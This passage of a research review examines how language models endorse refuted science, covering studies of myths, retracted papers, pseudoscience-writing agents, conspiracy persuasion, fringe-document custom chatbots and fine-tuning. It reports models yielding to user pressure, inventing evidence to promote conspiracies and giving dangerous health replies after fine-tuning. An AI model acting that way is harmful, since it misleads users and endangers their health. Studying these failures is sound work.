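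The user's stated opinion also affected the answers. Koopman and Zuccon put either "I'm very sceptical of" or "I truly believe" in front of each statement. Models generally accepted the fewest myths from the sceptical user and the most from the believer. The difference was much smaller when the prompt included a web passage, perhaps because the model could then rely on something besides the user's opinion.

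One weakness of the comparison with people is that the scoring treats "False" as the right answer to all 50 statements, so a model that denied everything would get a perfect score. Including true but surprising statements would have shown whether the models were distinguishing true claims from false ones. TruthfulQA has a similar problem.

Some of the items are also disputable. There is evidence that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people, and whether intelligence tests are biased against certain groups depends on what "biased" means. Another supposed myth is that someone is more likely to help in an emergency if more people are present. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security footage of 219 street disputes in three countries. A bystander stepped in about nine times in ten, and this was more likely when more bystanders were there. A model's answer of "True" to this item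 may therefore reflect research published after the book. With only 50 items, four or five of this kind could account for the 8 per cent that Gemini and Llama 4 accepted.

Three of the 50 statements are what education researchers call neuromyths, or false beliefs about the brain and learning. They are that people use only ten per cent of their brains, that people are either left-brained or right-brained, and that teaching should match students' learning styles. In a separate 2025 study, Eileen Richter and colleagues gave several chatbots a longer list of true and false statements about the brain. The chatbots judged about 80 per cent of them correctly, better than teachers had, but often failed to object when a request for teaching materials was based on a neuromyth. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a review, cites a test by Bragazzi and Garbarino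 in which ChatGPT-4 labelled 85 per cent of the sleep myths false.

### Retracted papers

Models do much worse on retracted papers. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues collected 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections, warnings or other known problems. In September 2024 the researchers gave GPT-4o mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the paper's quality from 1 to 4, on the scale the British government uses to assess university research.

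None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Almost three quarters of the papers scored above 3 on average, which is "internationally excellent" on the scale. GPT-4o mini's training text ran to October 2023, and only eight of the papers were first seriously criticised after that.

For two further papers, the researchers mistakenly submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract. These papers' scores averaged 1.01 and 1.13, close to the lowest possible. This suggests that GPT-4o mini could use a retraction notice included in the prompt, but did not supply that information itself when given an ordinary abstract.

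The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for reasons that do not affect the findings, such as duplicate publication.

| GPT-4o mini's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or generally true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
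| Debated or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

Two thirds of GPT-4o mini's answers were at least partly favourable, and it called 12 of the 61 claims true in all ten runs. One of those was definitely wrong. A paper had named *Acinonyx kurteni* as the earliest known species of cheetah, but the only fossil was a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful with COVID-19. It doubted five claims in every run, and three of them concerned ivermectin, masks or vaccination during the pandemic.

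These figures do not measure how many false claims the model endorsed, because a claim in a retracted paper can still be true. Thelwall and colleagues also did not test claims from sound papers for comparison. If GPT-4o mini had called 90 per cent of those true, its 66 per cent for retracted papers would suggest some caution, but if it had called 66 per cent of them true, retraction would have made no difference.

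The first study did not establish whether the model lacked information about the retractions or had it and failed to mention it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three open-weight models directly whether 161 of the same papers had been retracted. All 161 had been retracted before October 2023, and the models' training text ran to at least June 2024. None of the models could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B identified 18 per cent of the papers as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 identified 16 per cent and DeepSeek R1 identified 12 per cent.

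All three models correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would have produced fewer than one such agreement, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. In a test on more than 34,000 papers that journals had not retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1 per cent of their clear answers. When a model did report a retraction, though, its explanation was usually partly or completely wrong. Some of the false reports included an entire retraction notice that the model had invented.

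The wording of Thelwall's prompt may have lowered the scores. It told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and many reasonably replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction. A plain question about what happened to the paper might have led them to recall more. But the wording does not easily explain why the models recognised some papers and missed others.

Thelwall also tested whether the models could tell from a paper's text that something was wrong with it. Their answers were not useful, because they reported "clear errors" in most of the ordinary papers, and Gemma 3 did so in nearly all of them. OLMo 3, a newer open model, shows the same weakness in a single published example in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), where it confidently repeats a scientific claim that later corrections had invalidated.

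### A medical audit with harder questions

In all of these tests, the models had to judge a particular claim or paper. In February 2025, for an audit in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues used questions closer to the ones people type into a search engine. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten prompts on each of five subjects, which produced 250 answers. Experts in each subject judged whether an answer could lead an ordinary reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

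Researchers rated 20 per cent of the chatbots' answers highly problematic and another 30 per cent somewhat problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. They had designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may overstate how often ordinary users get such answers. Some of the models were already old when tested. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT's model as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in 2022.

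Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers in the audit. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced few. When a user asks for a list of treatments and only one or two have good evidence, the model may fill the rest of the list with claims it would reject if asked about each one separately. This is a guess, since the audit did not test the same claim in both forms. If it is right, true-or-false tests such as Koopman and Zuccon's make models look more reliable than they are in use.

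Newer models do not always correct the mistakes of older ones. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 doctors, students and engineers wrote 376 difficult medical prompts. Reviewers found 16 per cent of GPT-4's answers inappropriate, compared with 20.4 per cent for GPT-4o, a later model. Updated models gave inappropriate answers to about a fifth of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately.

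### Do models do best where refutations are plentiful?

A model that learns roughly what its training text contains should do best on claims that many writers have refuted, and worst on claims whose correction is recent or is in a separate document that rarely appears beside the claim. The results broadly follow this pattern.

| Claim | State of the correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White people have larger brains | Old and widely discussed | All four models of 2023 denied it |
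| Black and white skin differ in thickness | Old, mostly in specialist papers | All four models of 2023 asserted it |
| Kidney estimates should be higher for Black patients | Issued in 2021 | Two of three models from 2023–24 raised them by 15 to 23 per cent |
| Fifty psychology myths | Many popular books and articles | Models of 2024–25 accepted 8 to 24 per cent |
| Findings of well-known retracted papers | Usually in a separate notice | Two thirds of GPT-4o mini's answers were at least partly favourable |

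Comparing rows within a study is safer than comparing rows from different studies, where the models, questions and scoring all differ. Omiye and colleagues asked the same four models about brains and skin in the same way, and the models were right about the claim with the better-known refutation. GPT-4o mini doubted claims about ivermectin and masks that thousands of articles had attacked, but accepted a claim about a cheetah that few people have heard of. In Tiller's audit, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Vaccine myths have drawn far more rebuttal, much of it prompted by Wakefield's paper, than claims about sports supplements have.

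How often people repeat a correction seems to matter more than its age. Whitmore and Sago published their skin measurements more than 20 years before Omiye's test, and the cheetah paper was retracted 12 years before GPT-4o mini endorsed its claim. Age does matter when a correction is too new to be in the training text, as with OpenAI's models and the lung statement.

For retracted papers, there is fairly strong evidence that models have trouble when the paper and its retraction notice are stored separately. GPT-4o mini gave retracted papers very low scores when the prompt included the notice. Thelwall's benchmark included three papers with "RETRACTED:" in the title, and models given the full text identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. When models had to connect an ordinary abstract with a notice they might have seen in training, they succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

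One result counts against the hypothesis. Among the 217 papers in the first retraction study, those with more online attention did not get noticeably lower quality scores (rank correlation −0.06, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.09). More attention should have given the model more criticism to learn from. But all 217 papers were already famous, and the attention measure counts praise and early news reports as well as criticism, so it may be a poor measure of how often each paper was refuted.

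Post-training is a more serious rival explanation. Developers work hardest on subjects where a false answer would cause harm or scandal, such as vaccines and racial differences in brain size, and these subjects also have the most refutations in print. Either post-training or the printed refutations could therefore produce good answers about brains and poor ones about skin. Researchers could separate the two with a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training text. They could count the refutations of each myth in that text and compare the model's answers before and after post-training.

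## How a refuted theory is revived in use

A model that rejects a refuted theory when asked about it directly may still support it in other circumstances. A user can tell the model to argue for the theory or give it a document that does. A company can train the model further, even on unrelated text, or change its settings or hidden instructions. The pretraining corpus contributes to what the model writes in each case, but how much it contributes varies widely.

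### Research agents told to support pseudoscience

*PseudoBench* (2026) tested research agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a study, write and run code, and report the results in a paper. Its claims came from Wikipedia's material on pseudoscience and a Chinese web forum for amateur theorists. A model rated the claims for absurdity, and the benchmark used 200 sampled from the most absurd, including one for a perpetual motion machine. Seven agents each received every claim, with some supposed evidence and instructions to produce a complete paper supporting it.

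GPT-5.4 marked every paper on 14 criteria. These made up three scores from 0 to 100: one for quality (*Q*), one for how closely the paper kept to the claim and its evidence (*A*), and one for how persuasive it was (*P*). The developers defined

resistance = 100 − (*Q* + *A* + *P*)/3.

The agent OpenClaw had the highest resistance, at 27.4 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest, at 15.4 per cent. No agent refused more than 4 per cent of the tasks outright. Each agent's average time to produce a paper was between 3.5 and 14 minutes.

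The resistance score is a poor measure of resistance because better writing lowers it. A paper as polished as those by Codex, OpenAI's agent, would score only about 70 even if it completely refuted the claim. An agent called EvoScientist came second with 26.9, but it substantially rejected or corrected the claim in only 3.5 per cent of its papers. That percentage, which the developers call implicit refusal, is a more useful measure. It ranged from 1.5 per cent to OpenClaw's 13.4 per cent, so the conclusion that the agents rarely resisted still holds.

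GPT-5.4 was also the model inside six of the seven agents, so it was mostly scoring its own work. To check its scoring, the developers had one person and two other models score 100 of Codex's papers. Averaged across the three scores, the person gave 79.3, GPT-5.4 gave 76.3, and the other models gave 81.5 and 85.7. GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem. But the check did not include papers by Claude Code, the only agent that ran on a different model, so Claude Code's last place may partly reflect bias in GPT-5.4's scoring. Because six agents shared a model, the results are also better evidence about GPT-5.4 than about language models in general.

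On a scale from 0 to 100, agents' claim preservation averaged between 85.8 and 87.1 for physics, engineering and earth science, but between 73.5 and 74.9 for mathematics and mysticism. The developers suggest that an agent can check a mathematical claim by calculation, while claims about souls give it little scientific material to work with. A false claim in physics comes with formulas, models and possible experiments, and is harder to refute immediately. If they are right, the ether theory would be easy for an agent to defend, because physicists spent decades working out its mathematics. This is a guess, because the test used claims chosen for their absurdity, unlike the ether theory.

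The instruction to support the claim made a large difference. When the developers gave Codex a neutral version of the task, implicit refusals rose from 7.0 to 48.5 per cent and the persuasiveness score fell from 74.2 to about 20. They say Codex still supported pseudoscience in the other 51.5 per cent of papers. That figure is probably too high, because it includes every paper that scored above the lowest mark for preserving the claim, and some of those papers may have weakened the claim considerably.

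Little of this depended on how the pretraining corpus covered the claims, since the prompt supplied both the claim and the evidence. Pretraining mainly taught the model what a scientific paper looks like, and post-training taught it to follow instructions. The most effective safeguard in the test was removing the instruction to support the claim.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Nobody outside the research team read the PseudoBench papers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how talking to a model with similar instructions affects people. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Many of the theories were about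 politics rather than science, but some involved physical claims, such as "chemtrails", the idea that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed on purpose.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and had similar results, with belief rising by 11.9 points and falling by 12.9. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards, so OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference.

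In the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. GPT-4o's effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking one stayed at 11.0. An automatic fact-checker with web access rated 5.9 per cent of its claims for the conspiracy theories false, down from 22.8 per cent in the second experiment. GPT-4o could evidently avoid most of its false claims, but did so only when instructed to be accurate. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can assert something in conversation even when it has learned enough to reject it.

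With the instruction, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations, and it often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o was less persuasive than before but still had some effect, because it could select suggestive facts and leave out their context. Checking each sentence separately would not catch these omissions. An advocate of race science can do the same by quoting real differences in test scores and omitting the explanations that don't involve genes.

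The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards, and the prompt gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did | Its claims rated false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

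GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, despite instructions to promote it. This shows that a developer can build in a safeguard that works without help from the prompt. But GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, wrote almost everything requested in PseudoBench. The two tests differ in their claims and instructions, so GPT-5.4 may be no weaker than GPT-5.2 in conversation. A safeguard that works in conversation may not work when the same model is writing a paper.

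Corrections also helped. After a chatbot promoted a theory to them, participants had a second conversation in which a chatbot rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came immediately, and a person misled by a chatbot at home usually won't get one.

Unlike the developers of PseudoBench, Costello and colleagues did not supply the arguments. The models must have drawn on what they had learned in training or made things up, and the researchers did not try to distinguish the two. The high shares of false claims from Grok and Gemini, which were allowed to invent evidence, suggest that invention played a large part.

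### Users who repeat a false claim

A user can also push a model towards a false claim without any instruction, by repeating the claim or arguing for it. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a test of seven models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably. Developers have since replaced all seven models.

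All seven models did worse on obscure topics, as models also did when asked plain questions. The training corpus therefore seems to matter more here than it does for direct instructions, since a model that has learned many refutations is harder to persuade.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested eleven vaccine myths on models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models rejected all eleven, even when the user posed as a convinced believer, although their answers to the believer were harder to read. In Koopman and Zuccon's test, by contrast, models generally accepted more of the psychology myths when the user believed them. Post-training could also explain this difference.

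In the Arizona study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every error when the researchers gave them a second chance. But some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation, so a user can't be sure that a model will keep to its first correction.

### Fringe physics in a custom chatbot

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, revived fringe theories by giving a model documents, without changing its parameters. They used Custom GPTs, a ChatGPT feature that lets users upload files and write standing instructions for a personal version of the chatbot. Two physicists selected ten papers on each of two subjects from viXra, an online archive of physics papers mostly outside the mainstream. The selection took about ten hours per subject.

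One subject was the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it but have no accepted way to derive it. Many have tried, including the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who argued between the wars that its inverse had to be exactly 136, and later exactly 137. The inverse is about 137.036. When asked whether a deeper law explains the number, the ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 answered that none is known yet. The custom version answered yes and offered derivations from the packing of spheres, the golden ratio, knots in spacetime and Eddington's own principle. It described its ten papers as "the literature" and said they agreed with one another.

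The other subject was gravitational waves, which physicists understand as ripples in spacetime and first detected in 2015. The custom version's answer described the LIGO observatory's signals as real, but attributed them to oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum. This error is harder for a non-specialist to spot than an outright denial, because much of the answer is correct.

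The physicists asked 11 questions and gave each answer a mark out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every answer, and the custom versions scored between 0 and 2. The physicists had also chosen the papers and written the questions, which is not ideal, but the gap is too large for this to explain much of it.

Besides giving the model the papers, Collins and colleagues told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Because the papers and the instructions were always used together, the experiment can't show which contributed more to the false answers. The pretraining corpus did not cause them, since the same model gave good answers without the papers and instructions. Ordinary users of such a chatbot would see neither the papers nor the instructions, so they would have little reason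 to doubt its answers.

### An invented disease

A chatbot can also find a document on the web without anyone uploading it. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light.

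In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström presents the project as a demonstration of how text gets from Common Crawl into a trained model. This is unlikely to explain the first answers, because developers usually stop collecting a model's training text months before they release it, and only a few months passed between the first posts and the answers of April 2024. Copilot also searched the web as it answered, so retrieval is the more likely explanation, and she mentions live internet access herself. By 2025 newer models could have trained on the posts as well. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help to distinguish training from retrieval.

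Removing the pages fixes the problem almost at once if the model retrieved the claim from them. But if the model learned the claim in training, the claim stays in its parameters even after the preprints are gone, as these now are.

Models may have missed the paper's obvious warning because search tools often pass them only short extracts from a page, just as training procedures cut up long books. People missed the warning too. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints in a paper for the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

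When she described the symptoms of bixonimania without naming it, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. Because the disease was invented, there were no genuine accounts of it, so the case shows how a chatbot handles a claim that no one has refuted. A theory such as phrenology poses less of a problem, because a search for it also finds the refutations.

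### Clinics and national IQ tables in search results

Businesses have more reason than hoaxers to get their pages into a chatbot's answers. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. Many clinics sell stem-cell treatments for these conditions without good evidence that they work. The researchers made 540 queries from five cities and collected the 5,025 links in the answers.

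Snyder and colleagues counted the sources that chatbots cited. Companies that sell treatments accounted for 23.4 per cent of the links, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7 per cent. Sellers' share was 53 per cent for Meta's Llama, 28 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for ChatGPT, 8 per cent for DeepSeek, 4 per cent for Claude and 0.8 per cent for Grok. The chatbots were all asked the same questions, so these gaps suggest that the choice of search tool and the rules for selecting sources have a large effect, and that the pretraining corpus explains little of the difference. The counts do not measure endorsement, because an answer can link to a clinic while warning against it.

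About 17 per cent of the links to sellers led to clinics that offered a behavioural therapy for autism and no stem-cell treatment. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in more searches. If so, text that marketers wrote to attract search traffic is now also reaching people through chatbots.

Race science has also appeared in AI search answers. People of Color in Tech (2024) reports that Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, searched Google for average IQ scores in different countries. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, gave figures from the work of Richard Lynn, a British psychologist who edited *Mankind Quarterly*. *Wired* confirmed this and found that Copilot and the search engine Perplexity also referred to Lynn's work.

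Lynn's tables assign a single average IQ to each country, often from small or unrepresentative samples. Many of the tables appeared in ordinary journals, which makes them difficult for a search tool to screen out. A tool that gives more weight to academic journals than to other websites might even cite them more often. Lynn published more than 100 papers in Elsevier journals, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*. Elsevier has been reviewing papers that used the data.

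Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* quotes Google's explanation that for some searches "there may not be a lot of high quality web content available". This is plausible for national IQ scores. Researchers who think such numbers are meaningless don't publish competing tables of them, so someone who searches for a number finds mainly Lynn's. Someone who asked whether races differ in innate intelligence would find far more criticism.

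Google's AI summaries seem to handle false claims better when the company has already acted against them. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared a week of summaries from January 2026 for searches about chemtrails and "15-minute cities", a town-planning idea that some people believe is a plot to confine residents. Researchers had criticised Google in 2015 for promoting chemtrail claims, and the company had moved those pages down its results. The 2026 summaries on chemtrails rarely mentioned the theory and generally debunked it, if briefly. For 15-minute cities, 12.5 per cent of the summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The ranking change probably helped with chemtrails, but the chemtrail theory is also much older and has attracted many more rebuttals, so the comparison can't show how much of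 the improvement was due to Google.

### Food-safety training that changed answers about medicine

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, giving it a short course of extra training to suit their business. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model support false claims on subjects that the new training text never mentions.

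In one experiment, researchers wrote 100 questions about food safety and had a model answer each one in three ways. The first answer was accurate and plainly written. The second had the same accurate content but was written in the style of a wellness magazine, with frequent references to purity and contamination. The third was pseudoscience. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked all three copies about other subjects. A GPT-4.1 judge scored their answers from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

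| Subject of question | Score before fine-tuning | Change after plain, accurate answers | Change after accurate answers in wellness style | Change after false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| History | 0.11 | −0.06 | +0.38 | +0.87 |
| Unrelated control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The changes in the second column are surprising because the model had trained only on accurate statements about food. Those in the third column are not very surprising, since those answers were false.

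The control questions make this result harder to interpret. They were about neutral matters, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, so the scores on them should hardly have changed. Yet those scores rose by 0.27 after the wellness answers and fell by 0.27 after the plain ones. The judge was probably responding partly to style, since a model that discusses jigsaws in the tone of a wellness magazine may sound credulous without saying anything false.

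The results of a second test are harder to explain by style. Graham and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user described a dangerous delusion, and scored how firmly each model pushed back. Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the copy trained on accurate answers in the wellness style scored 0.58, and the copy trained on false answers scored 0.10. When a user wrote about skipping insulin in the belief that blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes, the copy trained on false answers replied that with clear energy pathways "your pancreas remembers its true ancient function". The wellness copy was less extreme, but it responded sympathetically to a user who blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, whereas ordinary GPT-4.1 firmly corrected the mistake.

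Fine-tuning also revived race science. Graham and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning but defensible answers about economics, none of which mentioned race. They then asked this copy about the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book on intelligence and social class. It replied that genetic differences account for 70 to 80 per cent of the gap between Black and White IQ scores, a claim that ordinary GPT-4.1 dismissed. The researchers used leading questions to get such answers and present them as examples, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would see one.

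This route probably depends more than the others on the pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning answers about storing food don't mention chakras, and economics answers that never mention race don't discuss the genetics of IQ, so the model must have learned these claims before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently made it more likely to write as the kind of person who would make them, as the persona account of Joshi and colleagues predicts. Graham and colleagues also favour this explanation but have not tested it by examining the model's internals.

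Some obvious safeguards failed. OpenAI's screening passed all the training sets, including the false answers about food. The wellness copy scored as well as before on a standard math test, so a company that checked only its general ability would not have noticed a problem.

Other safeguards worked better. The simplest was plain writing. The copy trained on plain, accurate answers became slightly less credulous. A company can also preview the effect with little effort by putting five of its training examples in an ordinary prompt and asking about other subjects. This usually revealed the direction of the change but understated its size, and it missed some changes. Mixing in an equal amount of general training text also helped. It removed about half the shift in a model trained on left-leaning economics and most of it in one trained on right-leaning economics. The researchers did not try this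 on the food-safety sets.

### The same model through different interfaces

A company can change a chatbot's answers without outsiders knowing. It usually adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to each message a user types on the chatbot's website, and it can also switch to another model. Programmers can instead use an API, a connection that sends text to a named version of the model with fewer additions.

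In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina tested Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini models between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked each model to rate the reliability of a statement from 0 to 100, judging only by current science. The main statement followed the argument of Frank Salter, a former biologist who claims that ethnic groups have genetic interests to defend. The statement starts from the accepted idea that animals can spread their own genes by helping close relatives, then extends this to whole populations and presents migration as a threat to their genetic continuity. Scarso and colleagues object that ethnic groups are not kin in any biologically meaningful sense.

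The test also included two controls. One was a textbook account of natural selection, which every model rated between 95 and 100 on average. The other was a strong Lamarckian claim, that parents who build muscles through exercise will have children born with stronger muscles. Every model rated it between 0 and 5 on average, on every date and through both interfaces. This control is a rare direct test of whether models accept Lamarckian inheritance, and it shows that all these models can reject a well-known refuted theory when someone states it outright.

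The models scored differently on the ethnonationalist statement. In November 2025, through the API, the standard Fast versions of Grok, which powered the default chatbot on the social network X, averaged 70 and 74.8, the highest scores by a clear margin. In the table published by Scarso and colleagues, the Fast versions of Grok that reason before answering scored 50.5 and 54, and two Gemini models scored 40 and 45. Gemini 2.0 Flash had averaged 63.3 in the first round of tests. Scarso and colleagues therefore overstate the gap when they write that every other model scored between 15 and 35, and that the Fast versions scored two to five times higher than all of them.

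Grok's answers also changed over time.

| Dates of test | Version of Grok | Average through website | Average through API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October–3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In the first round, scores from the website ranged from 10 to 92. A week later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI, which makes Grok, had announced no new version. Scarso and colleagues could not determine the cause. It may have been an update to Grok's system prompts, which Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had shared a post about on 7 November. But the new scores also closely match those of the Fast versions, so xAI may have started sending website users to one of them.

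By February the website and the API gave opposite results for what was nominally the same model. The website's average of 5.5 is misleading, because 13 of the 15 answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. The researchers regard the zeros as a malfunction, because versions of Grok that gave reasons on the same website never answered 0. Someone at xAI could also have told the chatbot to reject such statements. Either way, a researcher who tested only the API would have reported strong support for a claim that the website usually rated 0.

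Other companies' models had smaller gaps, in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15 through the API and 35.7 on the website, while GPT-4.1 had averaged 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to conspiratorial thinking, also compares API and website responses, and notes that researchers almost never test the interfaces people really use.

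These scores are only a rough guide to endorsement. The statement mixes accepted biology with unsupported conclusions, so a score of 40 could reflect agreement with the biology alone. The prompt also told models to ignore political and moral considerations and to output a single number, so they couldn't explain their scores. Because all the results come from one statement, they don't show that Grok supported race science in general.

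Pretraining can't easily explain the overnight change or the gap between interfaces, because a company doesn't retrain a model from scratch in a week or keep a separately trained copy for its website. It may have contributed to the difference between Grok's Fast versions and Grok 4, but xAI has published little about their training. The pretraining data could also explain why Lamarck's theory fared so much worse than Salter's, because biologists have rejected the inheritance of acquired muscles in textbooks for a century, but few have written about Salter.

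Two safeguards helped for a time. In February, letting the Fast version of Grok reason before answering lowered its API score from 75 to about 49, though the default version did not reason first. Some models also refused to give a score. Claude Opus 4.1 declined in all 15 attempts on its website, on the grounds that a score would lend the claim scientific credibility, but it always answered 25 through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat declined in 9 of 40 API attempts. Their replacements rated the statement every time, and neither company announced a change.

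## Finding and filtering discredited science in a corpus

A developer could try to stop a model from endorsing phrenology by using a program to find the relevant documents among the billions in its corpus, then deciding what to do with them before training. Existing programs can quickly find documents on a subject, but they are much worse at telling whether a writer supports a theory, describes it or attacks it. A model's answers probably depend more on the writers' stance than on how much text about the subject the corpus contains.

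### Searching for exact wording

Five methods could help with the search.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | A phrase | A count and the documents that contain it | Paraphrases, misspellings and the writer's opinion |
| Output tracing | A model's answer | Training documents that share its wording | Sources that the model reworded |
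| Trained classifier | A document | A score for each category | Text unlike its training examples |
| Language-model judge | A document and instructions | A label, often with reasons | Errors that the judge shares |
| Knowledge-graph check | A statement | Whether a database of accepted facts supports it | Claims that the database does not cover |

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a phrase-search engine for four public corpora with a combined 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, like words in a dictionary. Every occurrence of "organ of amativeness" is therefore grouped together in the list. The engine finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the range it searches, without scanning the whole corpus. Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.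 The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for all four corpora.

Phrase search works very well when the wording is the error, as with "vegetative electron microscopy". It works badly for the ether of physics, because "ether" also names an anaesthetic and a cryptocurrency, and many old books spell it "aether". Scanning errors cause searches to miss more of the old text. Even a perfect count of a phrase would not show how many of the writers agreed with the idea.

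*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a second tool, which starts from a model's answer and works back to the training data. It was built for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all 3.2 billion training documents. The program finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training text. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long runs of unusual words. For each stretch it keeps, the program shows up to ten documents, ranked by how well their words match the whole conversation. The process takes four and a half seconds for an average answer.

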